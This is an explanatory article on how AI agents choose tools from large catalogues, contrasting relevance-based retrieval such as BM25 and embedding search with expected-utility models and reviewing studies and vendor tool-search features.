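# Relevance ranking and expected utility as models of how AI agents choose tools in large catalogues

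## How an agent picks one tool from thousands

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are external functions or services such as a database query or a weather service. The model receives each tool as a name, a description and a list of parameters. The tools an agent can call make up its tool catalogue. A small agent may have five tools, while an agent with access to a company's email, code repositories, dashboards and customer records may have hundreds or thousands, several of which do nearly the same job. At each step of a task, the agent has to choose one.

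Two common models describe how an agent chooses a tool. Under relevance ranking, the agent picks the tool whose text best matches the request. Under expected utility, a concept from decision theory, the agent picks, or behaves as though it picks, the tool whose expected benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. The two models very often predict the same tool. To see where they can differ, one needs to know what happens between the user's request and the tool call.

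### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents a feature that lets Claude models search a catalogue of tools. In one example, a user asks for the weather in San Francisco. The developer has supplied every tool definition in advance and marked most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the prompt. The model starts with the request, a search tool and perhaps a few tools that the developer left loaded. It searches for "weather". The search covers every tool's name, description and parameter texts, and returns up to five matches by default. The system adds the full definitions of those matches to the prompt. The model then picks `get_weather` and writes a call with the tool's name and the arguments "San Francisco" and "fahrenheit". The developer's application runs the call and returns the result, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

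The tools that the search returns form the shortlist. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence as typical, in which a retriever finds the k most relevant tools, their metadata goes into the prompt, and the model reasons about them and chooses. There the retriever works from the user's request, whereas Claude writes its own query, so Claude's rewording affects the shortlist. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts this sequence in a loop, where the agent plans a step, selects a tool, fills in the parameters, observes the feedback and repeats until the task is complete. A long task therefore involves many tool choices, and later ones can draw on the results of earlier ones.

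Search systems rank tools as if they were short documents, and they do so in two main ways. BM25, a formula from document search, scores a tool by the query words that its text contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeats of a word add less and less, and a correction keeps long descriptions from winning on length alone. BM25 gives no credit to a description that mentions only a "forecast" when the query asks for "weather". Dense retrieval tries to repair this with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained encoder computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of semantic similarity between a request q and a definition d is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

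cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated.

Researchers usually grade a shortlist by recall@k, the share of the tools labelled correct for a request that appear among its k entries. If a request has two correct tools and a shortlist of five contains one of them, recall@5 is 50%. A good substitute that nobody labelled correct doesn't count towards the score. Recall still matters a great deal here because the model receives definitions only for shortlisted tools, so it cannot choose a tool that was left out, however reliable that tool is.

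### What a definition contains and what it leaves out

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Tool providers run MCP servers. The application that contains the model, called the host, connects to one or more servers and sends each a `tools/list` request to get its tool definitions. When the model chooses a tool, the host sends that tool's server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits alongside its July release.

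The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) lists seven fields for a tool definition: a name, a display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema and annotations. The example weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for a location", and its input schema takes one piece of text, a city name or zip code. The definition has no field for how often the tool succeeds, how long it takes or what it costs.

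Annotations come closest to describing a tool's consequences. They are four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. Host applications use them mostly to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Many servers ship without any, according to a March post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Server developers write the hints for their own tools, and under the specification clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A self-reported success rate would presumably have the same problem.

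A server can still attach extra data in a free-form field, `_meta`. CTX Protocol, a service through which developers sell tool calls, uses it for a price in dollars per call, and leaves tools without that price out of the results when an agent searches for calls to buy individually. This is an exception because, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out, off-the-shelf clients do not read keys they were not built to handle. The prompt includes even less than the seven fields. In the set-up that *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes, the model receives only the name, description and input schema of each tool.

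An outcome record, meaning data on a tool's success rate, latency, price or errors, therefore has to come from somewhere else, and someone has to call the tool and record the results. The test platform in *NetMCP* (2025) does this for web search servers. It computes their latency and failure rate, and treats any delay above one second as an outage. The protocol itself reports outcomes only after a call, when a failed tool returns an error message that the client should pass on to the model. That message may affect the next choice within the same task, but it is lost by the next conversation unless the application has stored it.

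### Why large catalogues outgrow the prompt

The simplest design puts every tool definition in the prompt, with no search. This works well for a few tools, but a prompt can hold only a limited number of tokens, the fragments of about a word or less that language models read. Anthropic estimates that a typical set-up with five services (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) uses about 55,000 tokens on definitions before the model does any work. Searching first typically cuts this by more than 85%, which would leave about 8,000 tokens. Without a search, a catalogue of 47,000 tools would take up 4.7 million tokens even at 100 tokens per definition.

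*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) attributes much of the cost of MCP agents to largely stateless model services, which require the application to resend the context with every request. Under MCP's July revision, servers should list their tools in a fixed order so that applications can reuse cached prompts. Caching makes the repetition cheaper, but the model still has just as many tools to choose from.

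The number of options may be a bigger difficulty than the expense. According to Anthropic, Claude's ability to pick the right tool degrades beyond 30 to 50 available tools. This is a rule of thumb from the documentation for Anthropic's own product for addressing the problem, and no experiment is given to support it. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) provides a partial check. It tested the model GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 tasks, each with a flat list of about 15 tools, then added random tools to the list. The answers covered 76.4% of the expected claims with the original list, 75.6% with 30 more tools and 70.0% with 50 more. The main drop therefore came between about 45 and 65 tools, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's range. However, the test covered only one model and a small set of tasks, and random extra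 tools are probably easier to ignore than near-duplicates of the right one.

### How often several tools can do the same job

The two accounts can predict different choices only when more than one tool can do the task. If only one tool in the catalogue can send an email, its description will match the request best and its expected outcome will also be best. How often the predictions can differ therefore depends on how common functionally equivalent tools are. These tools accept the same kind of request and return the same kind of answer, but may differ in quality, speed or price.

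Much of the research on large catalogues uses ToolBench, a collection of real web services from RapidAPI Hub, a marketplace for programming interfaces (APIs). *ToolLLM*, which introduced the collection, reported 16,464 APIs in 49 categories. Fang and colleagues use the same name for a catalogue of nearly 47,000 tools, so a result "on ToolBench" is hard to interpret without the catalogue's size. The requests are synthetic, written by ChatGPT to involve APIs that had already been collected. A request written with a particular tool in mind may well echo that tool's description more closely than a real user's request would, which is a reason for some caution about text matching's results on the benchmark.

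The best count for MCP so far comes from the same October 2026 study by Tang and colleagues. They collected listings from 17 marketplaces, removed duplicates to get 124,267 distinct servers, and extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the servers' source code. They then sorted the usable specifications into a tree with 18 broad domains at the top and 58,915 capabilities at the bottom. A capability groups tools that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource. For example, the capability of sending an email through Gmail includes 18 tools from different servers, such as `send_gmail_message`, `send_via_gmail` and `gmail_send`.

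Agents normally have a choice of tools, since 98.5% of the tools in the tree have at least one alternative under the same capability and 74.1% have at least 20. Nearly a quarter of the capabilities contain a single tool, but together these hold only about 1.5% of the tools. In software development, tools are spread over 8,213 capabilities, the largest of which holds 0.8% of the field's tools, so the hard part is finding the right capability. Mathematics has 154 capabilities, and the five largest hold over a third of its tools, so more of the work is choosing among similar tools.

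These percentages count any tool in the same group as an "alternative". When Tang and colleagues had a second language model judge a sample of 200 tools, it found 85% of same-group pairs to be truly comparable. More importantly, the percentages cover the entire public ecosystem, and a given agent connects to only a small part of it. Relevance ranking and expected utility can predict different choices only where that agent's own catalogue holds two or more equivalent tools.

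It is harder to say whether the equivalents differ in ways that matter to a user. Tang and colleagues found large differences in how developers build and maintain them. In 41% of comparable pairs, one tool's code was over 2.5 times as complex as the other's, and in 60% of groups, developers had recently worked on some projects but not others. These differences are plausible signs of unequal reliability. But the study analysed source code without running the tools, so it contains no success rates or response times. It also left out closed-source and remote-only servers, which may include many of the paid services.

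### Two formulas and three questions

With the steps in view, each account fits in a line. Let q be the request, t a tool and d the text of its definition. Under relevance ranking, the agent chooses the tool whose definition has the highest match score:

choose the tool with the highest s(q, d)

Here s may be a BM25 score, a cosine, or some less explicit judgement of fit that the model makes as it reads. Under expected utility, the agent chooses the tool whose call has the highest probability-weighted value after costs:

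choose the tool with the highest EU(t | q), where EU(t | q) = Σ P(o | t, q) · V(o) − C(t)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o of the call, where P is the probability of each outcome, V is its value to the user, and C is the cost of the call in money and waiting time. In an invented example with two weather tools, a correct forecast is worth 1 and a failure 0. Tool A has a match score of 0.82, succeeds 70% of the time and costs 0.02. Tool B has a match score of 0.79, succeeds 95% of the time and costs 0.05. An agent that ranks by relevance picks A, but one that maximizes expected utility picks B, which has an expected utility of 0.90 compared with 0.68 for A.

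In the usual design, the search step is relevance ranking by construction, because BM25 and cosine similarity use only text. It is less clear whether the model's final pick from the shortlist follows relevance or expected utility. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats that pick as a function of the query and the observable metadata, with "no tool" as one possible result. This doesn't rule out expected utility, because a model could estimate it crudely from text alone. For example, it could take a claim to official status in a description as evidence that a call will succeed, and it may know something about the provider from its training data.

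People can also argue past one another by confusing three separate questions. The descriptive question is what agents do, including which information affects their choices and how. The normative question is what they should do, given what the user wants and the harm a failed call would do. The predictive question is which formula best forecasts their choices on new requests. An answer to one may not answer another. If the developers of reliable tools also tend to write clearer descriptions, an expected-utility formula could forecast the choices of an agent that only matches text. And an agent could choose by matching text even though its user would be better off if it consulted an outcome record.

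The experiments in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* record which tool a model calls but never run the tool. They can help describe and predict agents' choices, but they cannot show whether those choices were good. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models choose very unevenly among equivalent tools, but how much this harms users depends on how well the favoured tools perform.

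## The case that agents choose by relevance

When a model picks a tool, it has read the tool's definition, but it cannot see the tool's code or know how the call will turn out. The strongest argument for the relevance account starts from this fact. *From Docs to Descriptions* breaks each tool into four parts: a name, a description, a parameter schema, and an implementation, which is the code that does the work. The model sees only the first three, so its choice takes this form:

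choose the tool with the highest P(t | q, M; θ)

Here q is the request, M is the visible part of tool t's definition, and θ is the model's learned parameters. The formula does not include the tool's implementation. The paper concludes that the probability of choosing a tool depends mostly on how closely its description matches the request in meaning.

The argument applies whether the model reads every definition, receives a shortlist from a search, or works down a hierarchy of categories, because all three designs rely on the description at some point. It also predicts that the model may find no match and make no call if the right tool has a vague description, and that it may choose a wrong tool whose description is very general. If two tools run identical code, the model can distinguish them only by their text. In the paper's test with five equivalent servers, gpt-4o-mini chose the one with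 an improved description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The premise is hard to dispute at the start of a conversation, but it does not establish that agents choose by relevance. A tool's text can influence the choice for reasons other than how well it fits the request, such as a claim that the tool is official. The model can also draw on what it already knows about a provider or, in a long task, on an earlier failure of another tool.

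The experiment excluded some of these influences by opening a new session for every query, so the model had no earlier results to use, and by giving the tools random identifiers as names. The argument should work best under these conditions. A narrower claim seems safer. When a model has no information about the tools beyond their definitions, and the definitions contain little about quality, fit with the request is nearly all it has to go on. This is probably the case for most tools in a large public catalogue.

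### How vector search makes a shortlist

The search step is easier to examine than the model's own choice, because developers write its scoring rule down. Before any request arrives, the system turns each tool definition into a short document, computes an embedding for it, and stores the result in an index. When a request comes in, the system embeds it with the same encoder and passes on the closest tools:

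shortlist(q) = the k tools with the highest cos(q, d)

The rule always returns k tools, even when all of them are poor matches, unless the developer also sets a minimum score.

In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this design on 121 tools from five MCP servers: GitHub, Slack, the MySQL database, a file system, and a small server for time and weather. They described each tool in a document listing its name, purpose, capabilities and parameters. They then ran 140 queries, ranging from "What files are in /home/user?" to "Help me with my project", and scored shortlists of several sizes.

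With three tools on the shortlist, 97.1% of queries had at least one relevant tool among them. This hit rate is a more lenient measure than recall, which was only 59.6% with three tools and reached 90.6% with ten. The precision and recall figures imply that a typical query had about three relevant tools, so a shortlist could count as a hit while missing most of them. That does no harm if the three are interchangeable, but a task that needs all three may fail.

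The small catalogue also makes the search easier because each server covers a different kind of work. A request about a pull request points almost only to GitHub, so much of the job is recognizing the topic. The file system server was harder, which Mudunuri and colleagues attribute to the similarity of operations such as reading, writing and copying a file. Only about half of the tools on its three-item shortlists were relevant. The study shows that embeddings can find the right area and usually a suitable operation, but it cannot show how they rank competing providers of the same operation, because the catalogue has no second GitHub server or rival weather service.

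Some of the figures also look wrong. With a shortlist of one, precision and hit rate should be identical, because both measure whether the single returned tool is relevant, but the study reports 92.1% and 85.0%. It also reports a 99.6% saving in tokens at every shortlist size. Ten definitions out of 121 would normally take up about 8% of the tokens, so the saving at that size should be closer to 92%. The broad pattern is believable, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

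### Keywords, embeddings and the two together

*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings with keyword ranking in a larger test. A language model wrote requests in the style of five invented types of user, from novices who describe a problem in plain words to experts who name the tool they want. Each search method then searched for one correct tool among 2,000. BM25 ranked that tool in the top ten for 61% of requests. TF-IDF, an older way of weighting keywords, did so for 75%, and a small embedding model for 88%.

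All three methods may do better here than they would with real users, because the requests were generated from the tools' own metadata and contain few typos or fragments.

Keyword search still has an advantage when the exact word matters, as with a product name or an internal code, so some systems use both methods. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes PayPal's search over more than 2,000 internal tools. It formally defines the problem as choosing k tools that maximize relevance to the query, from the servers the user has permission to use, which is close to the relevance account.

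The PayPal system merges a BM25 list and an embedding list by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses each tool's position in the two lists and ignores the scores behind it. In its usual form the formula is:

score(t) = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the tool's positions. A tool in third place on both lists scores 0.0317, just ahead of one that comes first on one list and tenth on the other, at 0.0307. Agreement between the two methods therefore counts for more than a single first place. Because only positions matter, the system does not have to put BM25 scores and cosines on a common scale.

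Agents at PayPal start with two tools, one to search the catalogue and one to run whatever the search finds. Under the search tool's description, the model must search first and never guess a tool's name. Saha and colleagues report that this design cut tool definitions from 140,200 tokens to about 1,300. It also lets the agent reach a tool only through a relevance search. Permissions are the only part of the stated problem unrelated to text, and they determine whether a user may call a tool, not whether the call will work.

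### Searches that the model writes

At PayPal the model writes the search query itself, as Claude does in Anthropic's tool search. This could help when a request is long or describes a goal without mentioning the operations involved, but it could hurt if the model drops the one word needed to find the tool.

Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Plan or Retrieve First?*, measured both effects at Apple on 46,984 endpoints from ToolBench. In their retrieve-first design, the system embeds the user's request and takes the five closest tools. In the plan-first design, the model sees no tools at first. It invents short sketches of the tools it would like to have, each with a made-up name and a reason. The system then scores every real tool by its closest match to any of these sketches:

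score(t) = the highest cos(s, d) over all sketches s

Retrieving first did better on requests that involve a single service. It had higher recall on 63 of 200 requests, planning first had higher recall on 33, and the two tied on the rest. On requests that need several tools from one category, planning first had higher recall on 69 and retrieving first on 30. Planning first also did better on the 100 requests that cross categories, but the difference in recall was small enough to be chance.

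Individual examples explain the reversal. One user asks for programming memes from Reddit, and the raw request directly matches a ToolBench service called Programming Memes Reddit. The model's sketch, `reddit_api_client`, is more general and leads to the wrong tool. Another user wants a horoscope app that covers all the zodiac signs, and the sketch `get_all_zodiac_signs_data` finds the right endpoint while the raw request does not. Sketches also split a request into parts, so a request about a trip to London can lead to separate searches for hotels and currencies.

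Part of the planning advantage comes from searching more widely, since the model writes about 2.4 sketches per request. When Zhang and colleagues let the retrieve-first design return ten tools, its recall on the several-tool group rose to 18.6%, about the same as planning first with five, but the model had twice as many tools to read. When both designs returned ten tools, planning first was ahead again, at 23.4%. Planning first needs an extra model call before the search can start and uses roughly twice as many tokens per request.

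Both designs scored low, which matters more than the gap between them. With a list of five tools, retrieving first found 37% of the labelled tools on single-service requests and 14% in the several-tool group, while planning first found 29% and 19%. These scores look worse than they are because the labels include every endpoint called in a reference solution. That averages 6.5 endpoints in the several-tool group, more than a list of five can hold. Recall also counts unlabelled substitutes as misses.

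Even so, text matching at this scale is much less dependable than the 121-tool study suggests. Cosine similarity is little help in spotting a bad match. On single-service requests, it averaged 0.874 for sketches that led to a relevant endpoint and 0.872 for those that led to an irrelevant one.

Other designs train the model to search better. In *Beyond Single-Shot*, Fang and Glass (2026) train a model to split a request into sub-tasks and write a query for each, first on synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning. In *ToolOmni* (2026), the agent decides whether to search, may search several times, and then picks a subset of the tools it finds. It learns by trial and error, both in searching for tools and in running them, so results can shape the queries it learns to write. During a search, though, the system still ranks tools by the cosine similarity between the query and each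 tool's definition.

### Letting the agent say what it needs

In *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025), when the agent notices that it cannot do the next step alone, it writes a search query with two fields, one for the server or platform it wants and one for the operation. An agent asked to debug a file might first request a file-reading tool, then an editor, then something to run the corrected code. It can also reword a request if the first search returns nothing useful.

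The system matches the first field against descriptions of 308 servers and keeps the best ones. It then matches the second field against the tools on those servers, and ranks them by a combined score:

score = (server match × tool match) × the larger of the two

The last factor favours a tool that matches very well on one field. Suppose one tool has a server match of 0.9 and a tool match of 0.6, while another has 0.75 for both. Multiplying only the two matches puts the second tool ahead, by 0.563 to 0.540, but including the last factor puts the first tool ahead, by 0.486 to 0.422.

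Fei and colleagues argue that a request written by the model will be closer to the tool's documentation than the user's words are, and they state this as a general inequality between cosine similarities. The Apple results are evidence that the inequality doesn't always hold. On single-service requests, the user's wording was often the better query because it contained the name of the service. In MCP-Zero, the model can put that name in the server field, which may prevent some of these errors.

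Descriptions of individual tools also rarely mention the other tools that a job requires. To find the distance between two national parks, for example, an agent may have to look up coordinates for both parks and then do a calculation, even though the request seems to call for a map tool. *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a graph that connects servers, tools and intentions, where an intention is a short phrase for something a user might want to do. A language model generates requests for each tool, extends them into chains of several tools, and extracts the intentions. The graph links tools that appear together in a chain.

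At search time, SING matches the sub-task to intentions in the graph and spreads relevance outwards from them with personalized PageRank. This method follows random links through the graph, keeps returning to the starting points, and gives a high score to whatever it visits often. A tool's final score is a weighted sum of three parts:

score(t) = match with the description + match with its closest intention + graph score

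Shi and colleagues set all the weights to 1. The graph lets a search find a tool that shares no wording or meaning with the request, if it often appears alongside one that does. This notion of relevance is much broader than a single cosine similarity, but it has no term for success rate, speed or price. The links come from chains that a language model classed as plausible, and no one recorded whether those chains worked.

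SING outperformed MCP-Zero on three benchmarks across 7,471 tools. Agents with SING succeeded on 45.1% of MCP-Universe tasks, compared with 35.0% for MCP-Zero, and passed 40.2% of MCP-Atlas tasks, compared with 34.0%. SING's lead on MCP-Bench was under one point. An agent given the correct servers in advance passed 65.2% of MCP-Atlas tasks, so SING's graph left much of that benchmark's search problem unsolved.

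Before any ranking took place, Shi and colleagues removed 31.7% of their initial 1,141 servers, including deprecated servers and others that they could not run reliably. Outcomes had therefore already influenced which tools could be chosen. Ranking by relevance is more likely to select a working tool when many of the tools that would fail have been removed.

### The tool search that Anthropic and OpenAI offer

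The two companies' products show that text search is now an ordinary part of agent design. In November 2025, *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from Anthropic, announced tool search with two built-in methods. In one, Claude writes a regular expression, a character pattern such as `.*weather.*` that matches any text containing "weather". In the other, Claude writes a query in ordinary language and the system ranks tools by BM25. Both methods search only the text of tool definitions, and neither uses embeddings, although developers can supply their own search that does.

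BM25 came last in the HumanMCP test, but its queries there were the user's own words. Claude can choose its own keywords and search again if they fail. Anthropic advises developers to write tool descriptions with the words that users would use. It also recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools permanently in the prompt, so those tools are made available based on past usage rather than a search.

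In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic's announcement does not describe the tasks or give their number. The figures are also dated, since Anthropic's current documentation lists Opus 4.5 as deprecated and tool search as unsupported on models as old as Opus 4. The documentation covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 but gives no accuracy results for them.

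OpenAI added tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a test on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas with 36 servers connected. Putting the servers behind tool search cut total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this was internal testing. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Still, tool search raised accuracy by 25 points for Opus 4, by under 9 for Opus 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.4. This may mean that stronger models are less affected by a crowded prompt and that search now mainly saves money.

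OpenAI's method leaves more of the initial narrowing to the model. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, developers can group functions under a heading called a namespace, such as "CRM tools for customer lookup and order management". At first, the model sees only the names and descriptions of these groups or of whole MCP servers. It chooses which group to open, and the system then loads the deferred functions it needs from that group. If a developer defers a single function without a group, the model sees its name and description from the start, but not its parameters.

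According to the documentation, whose examples now use GPT-6.2 Astra, the model relies on a group's description to decide when to load its functions. This fits the relevance account, but the documentation gives no ranking formula for this step and no newer measurements. The matching also happens inside the model, where nobody can read a score as they can with BM25 or cosine similarity.

### From the shortlist to the call

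The shortlist strongly limits the final choice. In the Apple study, at least 96% of the tools named in the model's plans came from the shortlist. When the shortlist contained none of the tools labelled as correct, the model still planned to use wrong ones about 70% of the time. An agent that weighed the likely result of each call would presumably decline more often. But Zhang and colleagues did not run the plans, and some of the "wrong" tools may have been able to do the job.

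After the search, the model chooses a tool from the shortlist. Laddha and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the ten tools from each search, without their scores, and asked it to pick one. Its overall accuracy was 59% after BM25, 68% after TF-IDF and 76% after the embedding search. Dividing these figures by the share of shortlists that contained the correct tool gives its accuracy when that tool was available, which was about 97%, 90% and 87% respectively. The high figure for BM25 probably reflects easier cases, since a keyword search finds a tool only when the request contains its words.

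Those results fit the relevance account, but they fit expected utility equally well, because each request had only one correct tool and most of the others on its shortlist were unsuitable.

*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) suggests that shortlists with several usable tools may be common. It rescored search methods on a benchmark that accepts several correct tools for the same need, and the average scores of three embedding models rose by 4 to 10 points. Some of their apparent errors had been acceptable substitutes. This supports relevance search as a way to find usable tools, but the benchmark gives every substitute equal credit, so it does not test which one an agent would choose. The search would return the same shortlist whether the agent then took the closest match, estimated each tool's chance of success, or picked one at random.

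## The case for modelling tool choice as expected utility

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the calls the agent could make, including the option of making none. The states are facts that affect the result but the agent doesn't know, such as whether a service is running or whether its database covers the user's town. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which is what the call returns or changes and what it costs.

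Since the agent doesn't know the true state, it can only give each outcome a probability. For a tool t and a request q, P(o | t, q) adds up the probabilities of all the states in which calling t leads to outcome o. With costs subtracted separately, the expected utility of the call is:

EU(t | q) = Σ P(o | t, q) · u(o) − C(t)

This is the earlier formula with u(o) instead of V(o) for the value of a result. An agent that follows this formula calls no tool if it would do better without one.

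A tool's expected utility depends on how bad its failures are as well as how often it fails. In an invented example, two currency tools each cost 0.02 per call. Tool C returns the right exchange rate 90% of the time and an error message otherwise. Tool D returns the right rate 94% of the time and an out-of-date one, with no warning, the other 6%. If a right rate is worth 1, an error message 0 and an unnoticed wrong rate −1, tool C has an expected utility of 0.88 and tool D 0.86, so tool C is the better choice even though it fails more often. If the user is about to make a large payment and an unnoticed wrong rate is worth −10, tool D's expected utility drops to 0.32. The tools' definitions are the same in both cases, so their match scores would hardly change.

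### Where the numbers could come from

An agent can estimate the probabilities most directly from a record of past outcomes. If a tool worked on 930 of its last 1,000 calls, 93% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next call will work. But an average over all requests can mislead. For example, a weather service that is reliable overall may still cover one country badly.

A developer could also ask the language model how likely a call is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before trying it. Every model tested was overconfident, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve. Predicting how an outside service will behave is probably harder for a model than predicting its own coding success, because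 it can't see how the service works.

A more expensive method is to try every option. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment that can save its state partway through a task. At 1,036 saved points, they made a copy for each kind of action open to the agent, forced the agent to take that action, and then let it finish the task as usual. The agent could ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They scored each result as follows:

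utility = success − λ · cost − η · critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. The designer sets the weights λ and η. A small model learned to predict the three parts from the conversation so far, then chose the action with the highest predicted utility.

On unfamiliar types of task, this system raised the average benchmark scores of three agents by 0.022 to 0.058, though the confidence interval included zero for two of them. Critical errors became more common in every evaluation that counted them, even though the formula penalizes them. The system also did better when it intervened less. In the main tests, it handed control back to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, and handing back after two gave slightly larger gains. When it intervened throughout each task, scores fell by 0.07. One likely reason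 is that its training data was based on a single intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour.

The underlying estimates were also noisy. When Liu, Jiao and colleagues repeated the trials, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. A single trial of each option is therefore a poor guide to its expected utility. Most agents in real use cannot run even that one trial, because they have no copy of the world in which to test an action such as sending an email.

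Values raise a different problem, because a single call in a long task rarely finishes the job. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines the marginal utility of a call as the change it makes to the agent's chance of solving the task:

marginal utility = P(solved | calls up to and including this one) − P(solved | earlier calls only)

One can estimate the two probabilities by restarting the agent many times from each point, or one can have another language model compare the agent's position before and after the call. A call that returns a correct but useless fact is worth about zero by this definition. However, working out a call's value requires its result, so an agent that has not yet made the call would have to predict the value.

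A tool call's price, running time and answer length are easier to measure, but the agent may not know them in advance either. A provider can publish a price per call, but the other two become clear only afterwards.

### A controller that scores each step

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built a controller that decides what a language model does next. At every step it compares five actions: answering, retrieving documents, calling a tool, checking the work so far, and stopping. It takes the action with the highest score:

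score = gain − λ₁ · step cost − λ₂ · uncertainty − λ₃ · redundancy

The language model itself estimates how much an action would help and how unsure it is that it has enough evidence. Step cost is a rough stand-in for tokens and time, and redundancy penalizes actions that repeat earlier ones.

This is only loosely an expected-utility formula. The standard version has no separate term for uncertainty because the probabilities already account for it. It would also need no separate penalty for repeated searches if the gain estimates were good, because a repeated search would have almost no expected gain. The estimates are not calibrated probabilities, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not claim they are. A gain of 0.7 does not correspond to anything that happens 70% of the time.

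The controller was tested on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. ReAct is a common agent design in which the model alternates freely between reasoning and tool calls.

| Design | F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.072 | 93 |
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 |
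| Controller | 0.236 | 1,294 |
| Controller that also detects reworded repeats | 0.237 | 1,157 |

The controller scored lower than ReAct, used more than twice as many tokens and took about twice as long. The paper's main efficiency result, a 10.6% saving in tokens, compares two versions of the controller, shown in the last two rows. The model's estimates of gain and uncertainty had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.01 with the final score. The gain estimates did help the controller to stop. Without them, it used about 2,700 tokens per question and had a slightly higher F1 of 0.262.

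The designers chose the scoring rule and its weights, so the controller would trade quality against cost in this way with any language model inside it. Its behaviour therefore does not show whether the model itself prefers cheap or reliable tools. Liu, Zhao and colleagues see the adjustable weights as an advantage, since an operator who needs quick answers can raise the penalty on cost. The system had only one retrieval tool, so the experiment tested when to search and when to stop, but not which of several tools to use.

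### Whether models call tools when it pays

If agents choose by expected utility without a controller, they should call a tool when they can expect it to help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested this with seven models, a web search tool and a calculator. They divide the decision into three parts:

- Need is whether the model would do an unacceptable job on its own.
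- Utility is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it.
- Affordability is whether the gain is worth the cost. With a budget of K calls, the best plan is to spend them on the K tasks with the largest gains.

Utility in this sense is the difference between two actual results, and expected utility is a forecast of that difference. A tool's utility is also limited by how much the agent needs it, because a tool cannot improve an answer that is already perfect.

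Each model attempted every task once without the tool, once with a required call, and once with a free choice. The fourth policy, the optimum, combines the first two results by calling the tool only where the call raised the score. The table gives factual accuracy scores for the models' descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. The figures in brackets are the share of tasks on which the model called web search.

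| Model | Never calls | Always calls | Own choice | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
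| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Four of the seven models (the two Qwen models, Llama and Gemma) searched more often than was optimal and scored 0.05 to 0.13 below the optimum. The other three searched too little and scored 0.09 to 0.18 below it. No model scored higher by deciding for itself when to search than by searching every time, although the models that searched less saved money.

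The optimum is a demanding standard because it relies on hindsight, whereas an agent has to decide before it sees either result. Some of the differences between two runs are also luck. A fairer comparison is with an agent that makes good use of what it knows in advance. If searches were free and the agent couldn't tell which tasks would benefit, it would maximize expected utility by searching every time, because searching helps on average for all seven models. Llama's 100% search rate matches that policy. Mistral never searched, which is much harder to defend because it gave up an average gain of 0.13. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the optimum but gained nothing on average, which suggests that it often searched on the wrong tasks.

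The possible gains varied widely between tasks. Of the 500 tasks, searching moved GPT-OSS-120B to a higher score band on 154 of the 350 where it needed help, and to a lower band on 48 of the 150 where it had already done well. An agent that could tell these tasks apart could gain a lot.

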